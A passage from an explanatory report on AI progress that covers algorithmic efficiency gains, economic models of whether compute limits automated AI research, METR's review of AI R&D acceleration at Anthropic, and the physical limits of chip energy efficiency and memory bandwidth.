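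Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that such caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, since researchers short of compute would also learn to use it better.

However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the total compute used per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year. That could mean that good ideas are taking more compute to find, or just that researchers run bigger experiments when they have bigger machines. Barnett found that innovations developed on faster hardware also tended to use more compute in total, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP, and a low cap on compute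 would start to constrain research.

Barnett's conclusion conflicts with that of Gundlach and colleagues less than it appears to, because Barnett measured the compute needed to invent an algorithm, while they measured the compute needed to benefit from it. The transformer took little compute to invent but becomes more valuable as scale increases, so a strict cap on compute might have allowed its discovery and still prevented most of its gains.

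They do disagree about whether small experiments are enough to find the ideas that matter. Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment, so losing half of the innovations could mean losing far more or far less than half of the progress. The count also leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed an idea at large scale. According to Byrnes, exposing the error in Kaplan's rule took a series of very large training runs. Barnett's evidence is good support for the claim that people can invent useful algorithms with modest hardware, but much weaker support for the claim that they could tell, without large runs, which of those algorithms to build a frontier model on.

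### Breakthroughs or small steps

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a more detailed record than published papers. It is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

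METR (2026) used an AI system to help sort the records by how original each idea was. "Shallow" changes included updating a software library or adjusting a setting, and "moderate" ones took some expertise to adapt. Together they produced a speed-up of about 21-fold. Because the gains multiply, deeper ideas supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5. One record cut the time substantially just by adopting a newly released library, though other people had done sophisticated work to write that library.

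Most of the speed-up also came from outside the contest. Techniques that contributors imported directly gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, ones they adapted gave 3.0-fold and ones they invented gave 1.6-fold. But invention became more common over time. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. That idea was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 later adopted. Deep ideas kept appearing late in the contest, which one wouldn't expect if contributors had used up the good ones early.

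The speedrun's rules explain much of the difference between this result and the finding that the transformer and the rebalancing of data account for most progress. Contestants start from a transformer and keep the training data and approximate model size fixed, so they can't gain from a larger run, and the contest began after the two big changes had happened. Gundlach found no speedrun innovation that was clearly and strongly scale-dependent, and calculated that training at this size had become about 1.6 times as efficient each year since 2019. That is close to the rate the scaling experiments imply for small models. Progress within an established design therefore seems to come from many modest steps, while rare changes of design determine how much developers gain from additional compute.

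### Whether research is yielding less

If better AI algorithms were getting harder to find, the same research effort would yield less progress, as the equation for idea production predicts when β is positive. The public record doesn't establish that this is happening, partly because it documents progress much better than effort.

Progress hasn't visibly slowed. When Ho and colleagues compared the periods before and after each year from 2016 to 2020, algorithms improved faster in the later period every time, but the difference was pronounced only when they split the data at the start of 2017. They had too little data to detect a small change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. But capability also depends on compute, and progress can hold steady or speed up even while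 each unit of research effort produces less, if total effort is growing quickly enough.

Estimates that account for research effort vary around a return of 1, according to the Epoch AI review. A return of 1 means that doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, so each doubling takes about twice as much work as the one before. That is a much steeper increase than the 14% for chips. These estimates assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold, the return is several times higher. If much of the improvement came from larger training runs, the return to research is lower. Ho doesn't claim to know which correction is larger.

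The speedrun gives the most direct evidence on yield, and it shows no decline since January 2025. In July METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for every 1% reduction in training time, and neither this figure nor the average gain per record had changed much. METR had expected the hours needed to rise. It calls the estimates highly uncertain, and two interviews are weak evidence. Contributors may also have had more help from AI systems over time, which could hide a rise in difficulty.

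The speedrun also shows that progress over a short period can be misleading. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. Contributors had already applied a long list of improvements before the drop, so an observer that summer could reasonably have concluded that the easy gains were gone.

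Other areas of computing show that algorithms can run into limits. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) followed seven long-running efforts to make software more efficient. One was the search for faster ways to multiply large grids of numbers, in which theorists try to lower an exponent that sets how quickly the work grows with the size of the grid. They cut it from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. The chess program Stockfish, by contrast, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013. Despite the spread of AI tools, METR saw no clear acceleration in any of the seven efforts by August 2026. It noted, however, that AI companies might be keeping their best improvements secret.

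Those companies also hold most of the data that could settle the question. An outsider would need to know how many people and how much experimental compute they devote to algorithms each year, how many trials fail, and how much each successful change saves at frontier scale. For post-training, even the total compute used is mostly unpublished. Without these figures, a threefold gain every year could mean that ideas are as easy to find as ever, or that developers are using several times more resources each year to get the same improvement.

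## Whether a shortage of computing power limits automated AI research

If each improvement in AI takes more research effort than the last, developers must keep adding effort to maintain the pace, but skilled researchers are scarce. AI systems could supply the extra effort, because a company whose model can do research can run as many copies of it as the company's chips allow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) predicts that, soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more researchers or more capable ones.

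The main objection is that AI research requires experiments, and experiments require compute. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips can't run a thousand times as many experiments. This matters less if better thinking can make up for the missing experiments, but researchers disagree widely about how far it can.

### When the feedback accelerates

Leave experiments aside for a moment. In the idea-production equation, the growth rate of a technology A is proportional to S^λ × A^(−β), where S is research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research and their effort rises in proportion to the efficiency of their algorithms. S then grows in step with A, and the equation becomes

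growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If it equals 1, growth is steady. If it is below 1, each improvement adds less research effort than the next one needs, and growth fades.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, as in the earlier example, each doubling of A takes about 41% longer than the one before. Progress would slow more with a fixed team of people, because each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. With the values swapped (λ = 1 and β = 0.5), each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before. If the first took six months, A would reach infinity after about 20 months under the equation, though some limit would intervene before then.

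To estimate λ/β, researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought judged that AI software had recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, which probably outpaced the growth in the number of researchers, so it put λ/β above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes slower algorithmic progress, threefold a year, and counts experimental compute as part of research effort. Staff and compute at leading developers have also each grown about threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1, the boundary value. The forecast therefore depends on how much past progress is credited to compute, as well as on whether compute will run short.

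### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is cognitive labour, human or automated. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets the relative importance of compute, and ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable. When ρ is negative and only one input grows, the other becomes a bottleneck.

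If compute stays at K = 1, the weights are equal and ρ = −0.2, then L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, and the second term disappears. This leaves 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32, so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. This limit depends heavily on ρ, as the table shows for fixed compute and equal weights.

| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
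|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

With ten times the labour, the speed is between 2.4 and 3.2 for every ρ from −0.4 to 0, so researchers can learn little about the ceiling from early results of automation. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At ρ = −0.2, it is about 6 if the weight is 0.7 and about 410 if the weight is 0.3.

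Progress would eventually fall below the ceiling. Once adding labour no longer helps, research effort effectively stops growing, and rising difficulty slows progress as it would with a fixed team. If ρ is negative, a λ/β above 1 therefore produces acceleration that eventually fades, unless compute also grows or research gets easier as it advances.

Critics of the idea of a software-driven explosion have taken values of ρ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which implies a ceiling of roughly 6. Forethought reports that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2 to 100.

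### What companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the relationship using headcount, wages, research compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff and a company shifts strongly towards compute, the two must be good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures the strength of this shift and equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ below 1 means a negative ρ and a ceiling.

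When Whitfill and Wu treated all research compute alike, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68 after allowing for doubtful data. If that estimate is right, compute and labour are good substitutes, and limited compute would not cap the progress that abundant AI labour could produce.

The other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Such experiments have become more expensive because the largest runs have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

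Whitfill and Wu lean towards the version with large experiments and conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck, but their data are weak. They had a ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year, OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, even though the version with large experiments is about that number. Companies may also have chosen their mix for other reasons, such as investment deals that paid them partly in cloud computing. Epoch AI calls the bottleneck argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the earlier estimates as inconclusive.

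### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Forethought thinks that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because it considers estimates from manufacturing a poor guide. Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation could multiply labour by thousands or millions. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be nearer zero, perhaps because businesses redesign their methods around whichever input is plentiful. Automated researchers might make that adjustment in weeks. The economic studies also compare larger and smaller workforces, so they can't measure the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster.

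AI research depends on experiments, but the amount of compute an experiment needs isn't fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same compute. Researchers can also stop unpromising experiments early or learn from smaller ones.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near frontier scale count, because the frontier moves up as algorithms improve. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply to the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but a weaker one to a milder version, because some of the measured progress may have come from innovations whose benefits appeared only because training runs were growing.

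Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because unlimited talent could improve experiments in so many ways. Much of the narrowing of the range for ρ comes from this judgement, which is based partly on conversations with AI researchers. Overall, Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

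In the CES model, making experiments twice as efficient has the same effect as doubling the compute. It doubles the ceiling, from 32 to 64 when ρ = −0.2, and four doublings of efficiency would raise it 16-fold with no new chips. But there must be some limit to how little compute an informative experiment can use, and skill at choosing small experiments may not carry over to those that only a large cluster can run.

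Part of any such gain would have to come from better judgement about what is worth trying. Anthropic has compared Claude with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. The gap is modest, but judgement was expected to be the hardest part of research to automate.

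### How developers divide their compute

Developers' budgets show how much they value experiments. Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run behind each model released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and compared the total with reports of OpenAI's computing spending.

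*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
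| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figure for MiniMax is especially uncertain, because a single video model makes up about 40% of its estimated training cost. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending.

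Serving customers takes another large part of the total. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI puts research and development, including final runs, at $4.1 billion and inference at $2.7 billion. A developer could therefore gain only a limited amount of research compute by taking it from other uses. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more for other research. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers in 2025, its research compute could have risen by about two thirds, but it would have lost nearly all its revenue.

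So far, developers have eased the shortage mostly by buying more compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The ceiling in the CES model applies to a fixed amount of compute, and tripling experimental compute would triple it.

Automated researchers also use some of the compute whose shortage they are supposed to offset. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, in which AI systems write software for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, and OpenAI didn't publish its current level. Still, such growth means that labour is no longer an input separate from compute. Each additional AI researcher takes up chips that could have run an experiment, so a developer has to decide which use is worth more.

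### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could accelerate without any growth in staff or compute if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. These are the return to research (λ/β in the equation), the gain in capability from better algorithms, and the gain in research effort from greater capability. They assume the return to research is 1, and estimate from past models that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

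The best available figure for the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 ECI points since early 2025, when such tools had no clear effect. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising and that the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

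Their conclusion depends on assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year. With Ho's tenfold estimate from the previous section and the same growth in effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But research effort also includes compute, so making people more productive doesn't raise the total effort by the same factor.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, shows how large the difference could be, using a formula in which research speed is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the CES function with ρ = 0 and nearly equal weights. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, the researcher's output would rise 2.8-fold (the square root of eight). With compute fixed, research would speed up by only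 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8-fold, and researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its pace. AI-written code may be longer than it needs to be, which would reduce these gains.

With the same exponent, the survey's fourfold productivity corresponds to 2.1 times the research effort, or about 5% per ECI point, which is below even the lower threshold. This suggests that the loop wasn't sustaining itself in early 2026, but the inputs are too rough to show how far it was from doing so.

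The feedback could also become strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training that consists of two processes, each using half the computing power. If AI reduces one process's share to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles, and further work on that process achieves nothing. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and quickly clears the fruit within its reach. How long the surge in progress lasts depends on whether newer models can make harder improvements before the easy ones run out. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham judged that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they couldn't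 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these estimates rely on incomplete public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside review of a leading developer's internal work. METR staff had access from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

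The rate at which Anthropic's models gain points on the company's own version of the ECI rose 1.9-fold, so one year brought roughly as much progress as the previous two. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, but stressed that this number is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, the use of AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting people and not yet making important advances by itself, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

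Employees' estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. By Kwa's formula, a true 12-fold gain in productivity would speed up research nearly fourfold even with compute fixed. The measured acceleration is about half that, so either the staff were too optimistic or something else was holding research back.

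METR found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would be a serious bottleneck over the following 12 months. This finding deserves some weight because METR could see internal data that outside economists lack, and its team had not expected a large acceleration. But METR had little confidence in the finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

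A doubling of speed is also weak evidence about the ceiling, because with equal weights and fixed compute it is possible for any ρ above −1. Compute was not necessarily fixed either, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Anthropic may have had much more compute for experiments in 2026 than in 2025, in which case some of the apparent effect of AI labour may have depended on it. The review is good evidence that a shortage of compute had not prevented a substantial acceleration by October 2026, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI labour grew another hundredfold while the supply of chips did not. According to the newsletter thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, but that assumes the constraints will stay as loose as they have been.

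Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic cut the analysis of bottlenecks, among other material, from METR's report of about 100 pages. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team disagreed about parts of the result. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

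The figure of 1.9 also describes only one company, and AI-assisted research may improve the easily checked abilities it is based on faster than broader ones. It could be too low, since some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. To show whether compute is becoming a bottleneck, that analysis would need to include the pace of progress and how much the company's experimental compute and its use of AI agents have each grown.

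## Physical limits on chips and on linking them together

A shortage of compute would hold back automated research less if chips kept getting faster. Since 2018, the chips used in large training runs have become about 41% faster each year. Designers have achieved this with smaller transistors, larger chips, less precise numbers and circuits specialised for AI. Some of these methods will keep making chips faster for much longer than others.

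Chips do arithmetic with circuits built from switches called transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion of them on 814 square millimetres of silicon, about one per 10,000 square nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Manufacturers can still shrink transistors, but slowly. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite an industry roadmap for the spacing between neighbouring gates, the parts that turn transistors on and off. In that roadmap, the spacing falls from 48 nanometres to only 38 by 2037. If transistors shrank by that ratio in both directions, a chip would hold 1.6 times as many. The physical limit is much lower, with estimates of the narrowest workable gate ranging from 0.5 to 3 nanometres. But the rising research effort behind Moore's law suggests that reaching that limit will be expensive.

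A single piece of silicon can't get much larger, because the machines that print advanced chips expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, and the H100 already fills most of that. Manufacturers now join two or more pieces in one package. They can keep adding pieces, but each one costs about as much and draws about as much power as the last, so this raises the speed of the package much more than the speed per dollar.

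Some of the largest gains in chip speed have come from using less precise numbers. Long multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits shrinks the multiplication circuit to about a quarter of its size. In practice, each halving has roughly doubled a chip's speed. The H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit ones, and Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added fast 4-bit arithmetic. Two more halvings would leave a single bit per number, so there is little room left for further gains from lower precision.

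Specialised circuits, such as Nvidia's Tensor Cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers under one instruction and so need less control circuitry per multiplication. According to Ho and colleagues, the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that leaves about ten times the 4,800 or so in a bare multiplier. Better specialisation could therefore gain at most another factor of ten or so, and probably much less, because a chip also needs transistors to store and move data.

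### Why smaller transistors stopped keeping chips cool

For decades, shrinking transistors made chips faster without making them hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A transistor's power use is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

If a manufacturer halves a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, the capacitance halves, the square of the voltage falls to a quarter, and the transistor can switch twice as often. Its power use falls to ½ × ¼ × 2, or a quarter. Four of these transistors fit in the space of one original, so the power per square millimetre stays the same.

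This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To run at a lower voltage without losing speed, it must also switch on at a lower voltage, and each 60-millivolt cut in that switch-on voltage raises leakage up to tenfold at room temperature. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1,000-nanometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. A new transistor shape, the FinFET, cut leakage by orders of magnitude in the 2010s, but supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts, and the roadmap's long-range figure is 0.6 volts.

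With the voltage fixed, halving a transistor's dimensions only halves its power use at a given frequency. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so each square millimetre produces twice as much heat, and faster switching adds more. Designers responded by holding down clock speeds and adding more arithmetic units. The H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, slower than some desktop processors of 2002. Since this change in design, faster chips have required either more cooling or less energy per operation.

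### The minimum energy of a calculation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so each operation takes 7 × 10^−13 joules, about 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

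That ratio overstates the room for improvement, because one operation erases many bits. If a tenth of the 4,800 transistors in a 16-bit multiplier switched each cycle, and each switch erased one bit at the Landauer limit, the operation would take 1.4 × 10^−18 joules. The H100 uses about 500,000 times as much.

Real chips can't get close to the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. If the energy barrier protecting a stored bit were only that high, random thermal motion would often flip the bit. The chance of an error falls exponentially as the barrier rises. In a simple model, reducing that chance to one in 10^15 takes a barrier about 50 times the Landauer limit.

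Sending signals along a chip's wires takes far more energy than the Landauer limit, because each signal has to charge the wire it travels along. The capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire has barely changed as chips have shrunk. The H100 has roughly 240 nanometres of wire to charge per transistor, and charging that length to 0.7 volts takes about 2.4 × 10^−17 joules, some 8,000 times the limit.

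Ho and colleagues estimated how far conventional chips could improve by adding up these two costs. Their estimate covers CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × wire length × capacitance per length × voltage²)

They gave each quantity a range for an ideally efficient future chip. For example, a 4-bit operation would take 30 to 3,000 switches, and the voltage would be 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Then they drew random combinations from the ranges, spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. They left out leakage, which they calculated would usually be small. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Since a 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, this equals 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100.

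One standard deviation either side of the 200-fold estimate is a factor of five, which gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would reach a 40-fold gain over the H100, released in 2022, in about 2037 and a 200-fold gain in the early 2040s.

The voltage that chips need is a good reason to suspect that the true figure is towards the low end. The theoretical minimum is 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for reliable logic. According to one study that Ho and colleagues cite, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. That is twice the midpoint of the range Ho and colleagues use, and doubling the voltage would quadruple the energy lost in wires.

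For now, electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at American industrial prices. If chips became much cheaper, energy would make up a larger share of the cost, and the efficiency limit would then restrict how far the price of compute could fall.

### The memory wall

The 200-fold estimate covers mainly the short wires inside arithmetic units. Moving data to those units takes far more energy. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^−12 joules), while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Reading a 16-bit number from main memory therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

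Fetching data is also slow. An H100 keeps its data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) that the processor can do about 300 multiplications and additions on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from this memory. Unless the processor uses each number many times, it sits idle waiting for data.

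Most of the work in AI is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. To multiply two matrices with d rows and d columns, the processor does d³ multiplications and additions but moves only 3d² numbers, because it reads two matrices and writes one. It therefore does d/3 operations per number moved. On the H100, the arithmetic and the data movement take equal time when d is about 900. When d is half that, moving the data takes twice as long as the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle at least half the time.

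This imbalance, which engineers call the memory wall, has got worse. Between Nvidia's V100 servers of 2017 and its H100 servers, arithmetic speed rose about eightfold while memory bandwidth (the rate at which data move) rose 3.7-fold. The effect is strongest when a model writes text, because it produces one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. For a single user, it has to read every parameter from memory for each token and does only about one multiplication with each parameter. Companies get around this by answering many users at once, so each parameter read is used in many conversations.

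### Whether hardware progress is about to end

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers combines several of these points to argue that rapid AI progress will soon end. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and developed widely used methods for running models at low precision. Dettmers claims that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. In the past, improvements in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, supplied that growth, so costs rose only about linearly. Dettmers argues that GPU performance for a given cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, including 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, Tensor Cores and HBM. Dettmers expects the remaining gains, from better arrangement of chips in racks and data centres, to run out in 2026 or 2027. On this argument,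 costs must rise exponentially once chips stop improving, leaving one or perhaps two more years of scaling.

Dettmers's argument about precision is convincing, since there are few bits left to remove, but the historical argument is weaker. The cost of the largest training runs had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so costs were already growing exponentially when chips were improving quickly. Chip performance per dollar has also kept rising, by about 49% a year since 2023. Some of that may come from the one-off features on Dettmers's list, but a long enough series of one-off improvements can sustain a trend, as it did for Moore's law. Chips are also still improving in ways other than lower precision. According to Nvidia's announced figures, Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is about 3.3 times as fast as Blackwell on 8-bit numbers.

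Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on GPUs), replied a week later that developers leave much of their existing hardware's capacity unused. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu estimated that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that inference often reaches less than 10%. Training with 4-bit numbers would add more speed. Fu also pointed out that the models available in late 2025 were trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest ones.

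Better use of existing chips is also a one-off gain. Going from 20% to 100% of peak would multiply useful compute by five, equal to about one year of growth in training compute at the recent rate. Going to 40%, within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, would gain about five months. Some of the idle time comes from the memory wall. While a chip waits for data, better software can use its spare arithmetic capacity only by doing more work with the data already there. Fu has evidence that engineers can often write software that does this. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where the two debated, Fu also argued that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels.

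Dettmers's deadline hasn't fully passed. But in the year after the essay, the time horizon of leading models kept doubling in under four months, so any hardware slowdown did not visibly slow capability gains. Dettmers disagrees with Ho and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. A 200-fold improvement in arithmetic would be worth little if memory didn't keep up, and Dettmers is most pessimistic about memory.

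### Ways past the limits of conventional chips

Since moving data takes so much time and energy, the most immediate improvement is to shorten the distance it travels. In 3D stacking, manufacturers put layers of circuits on top of one another and connect them vertically, over micrometres instead of millimetres. HBM already stacks layers of memory this way, and the next step is to stack memory directly on the processor. Stacking processors on processors is harder because of heat. An H100 draws about 86 watts per square centimetre of processor, and two equally busy layers would have to shed twice as much heat through the same surface. Stacking therefore does more to ease the memory wall than to increase the amount of arithmetic a chip can do.

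Optical links help over longer distances. Sending a bit electrically takes more energy as the wire gets longer, while light loses very little in a fibre. Most of the energy an optical link uses goes into converting the signal at each end. Light can therefore carry much more data between racks for the same power, but it does little to shorten delays. A signal crosses 100 metres of fibre in about half a microsecond, while delays in a training cluster last several microseconds and come mostly from switches, chips and software.

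Analogue computing would avoid much of the data movement by doing multiplications where a model's parameters are stored. A chip can store the parameters as electrical conductances and apply voltages to them. The resulting currents are the products, and joining the wires adds them up. But electrical noise limits the accuracy, and converting the results back to digital form takes energy. Analogue chips are a better prospect for running trained models (inference) than for training them, because models tolerate imprecise numbers fairly well when answering questions, while training depends on accumulating many small adjustments, which noise can swamp.

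Reversible computing is the only one of these that could get below the Landauer limit, because it avoids erasing information. It also recovers most of the energy in its circuits by charging and discharging them slowly. Ho and colleagues excluded it from their estimate partly because designers would have to rework conventional chips substantially. Cost is another obstacle. Charging a circuit ten times more slowly cuts its losses about tenfold, but a developer then needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work. When a chip costs ten times as much as the electricity it uses, the extra chips cost far more than the electricity saved. The trade could be worthwhile only if chips became far cheaper relative to power.

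### Splitting one training run across many chips

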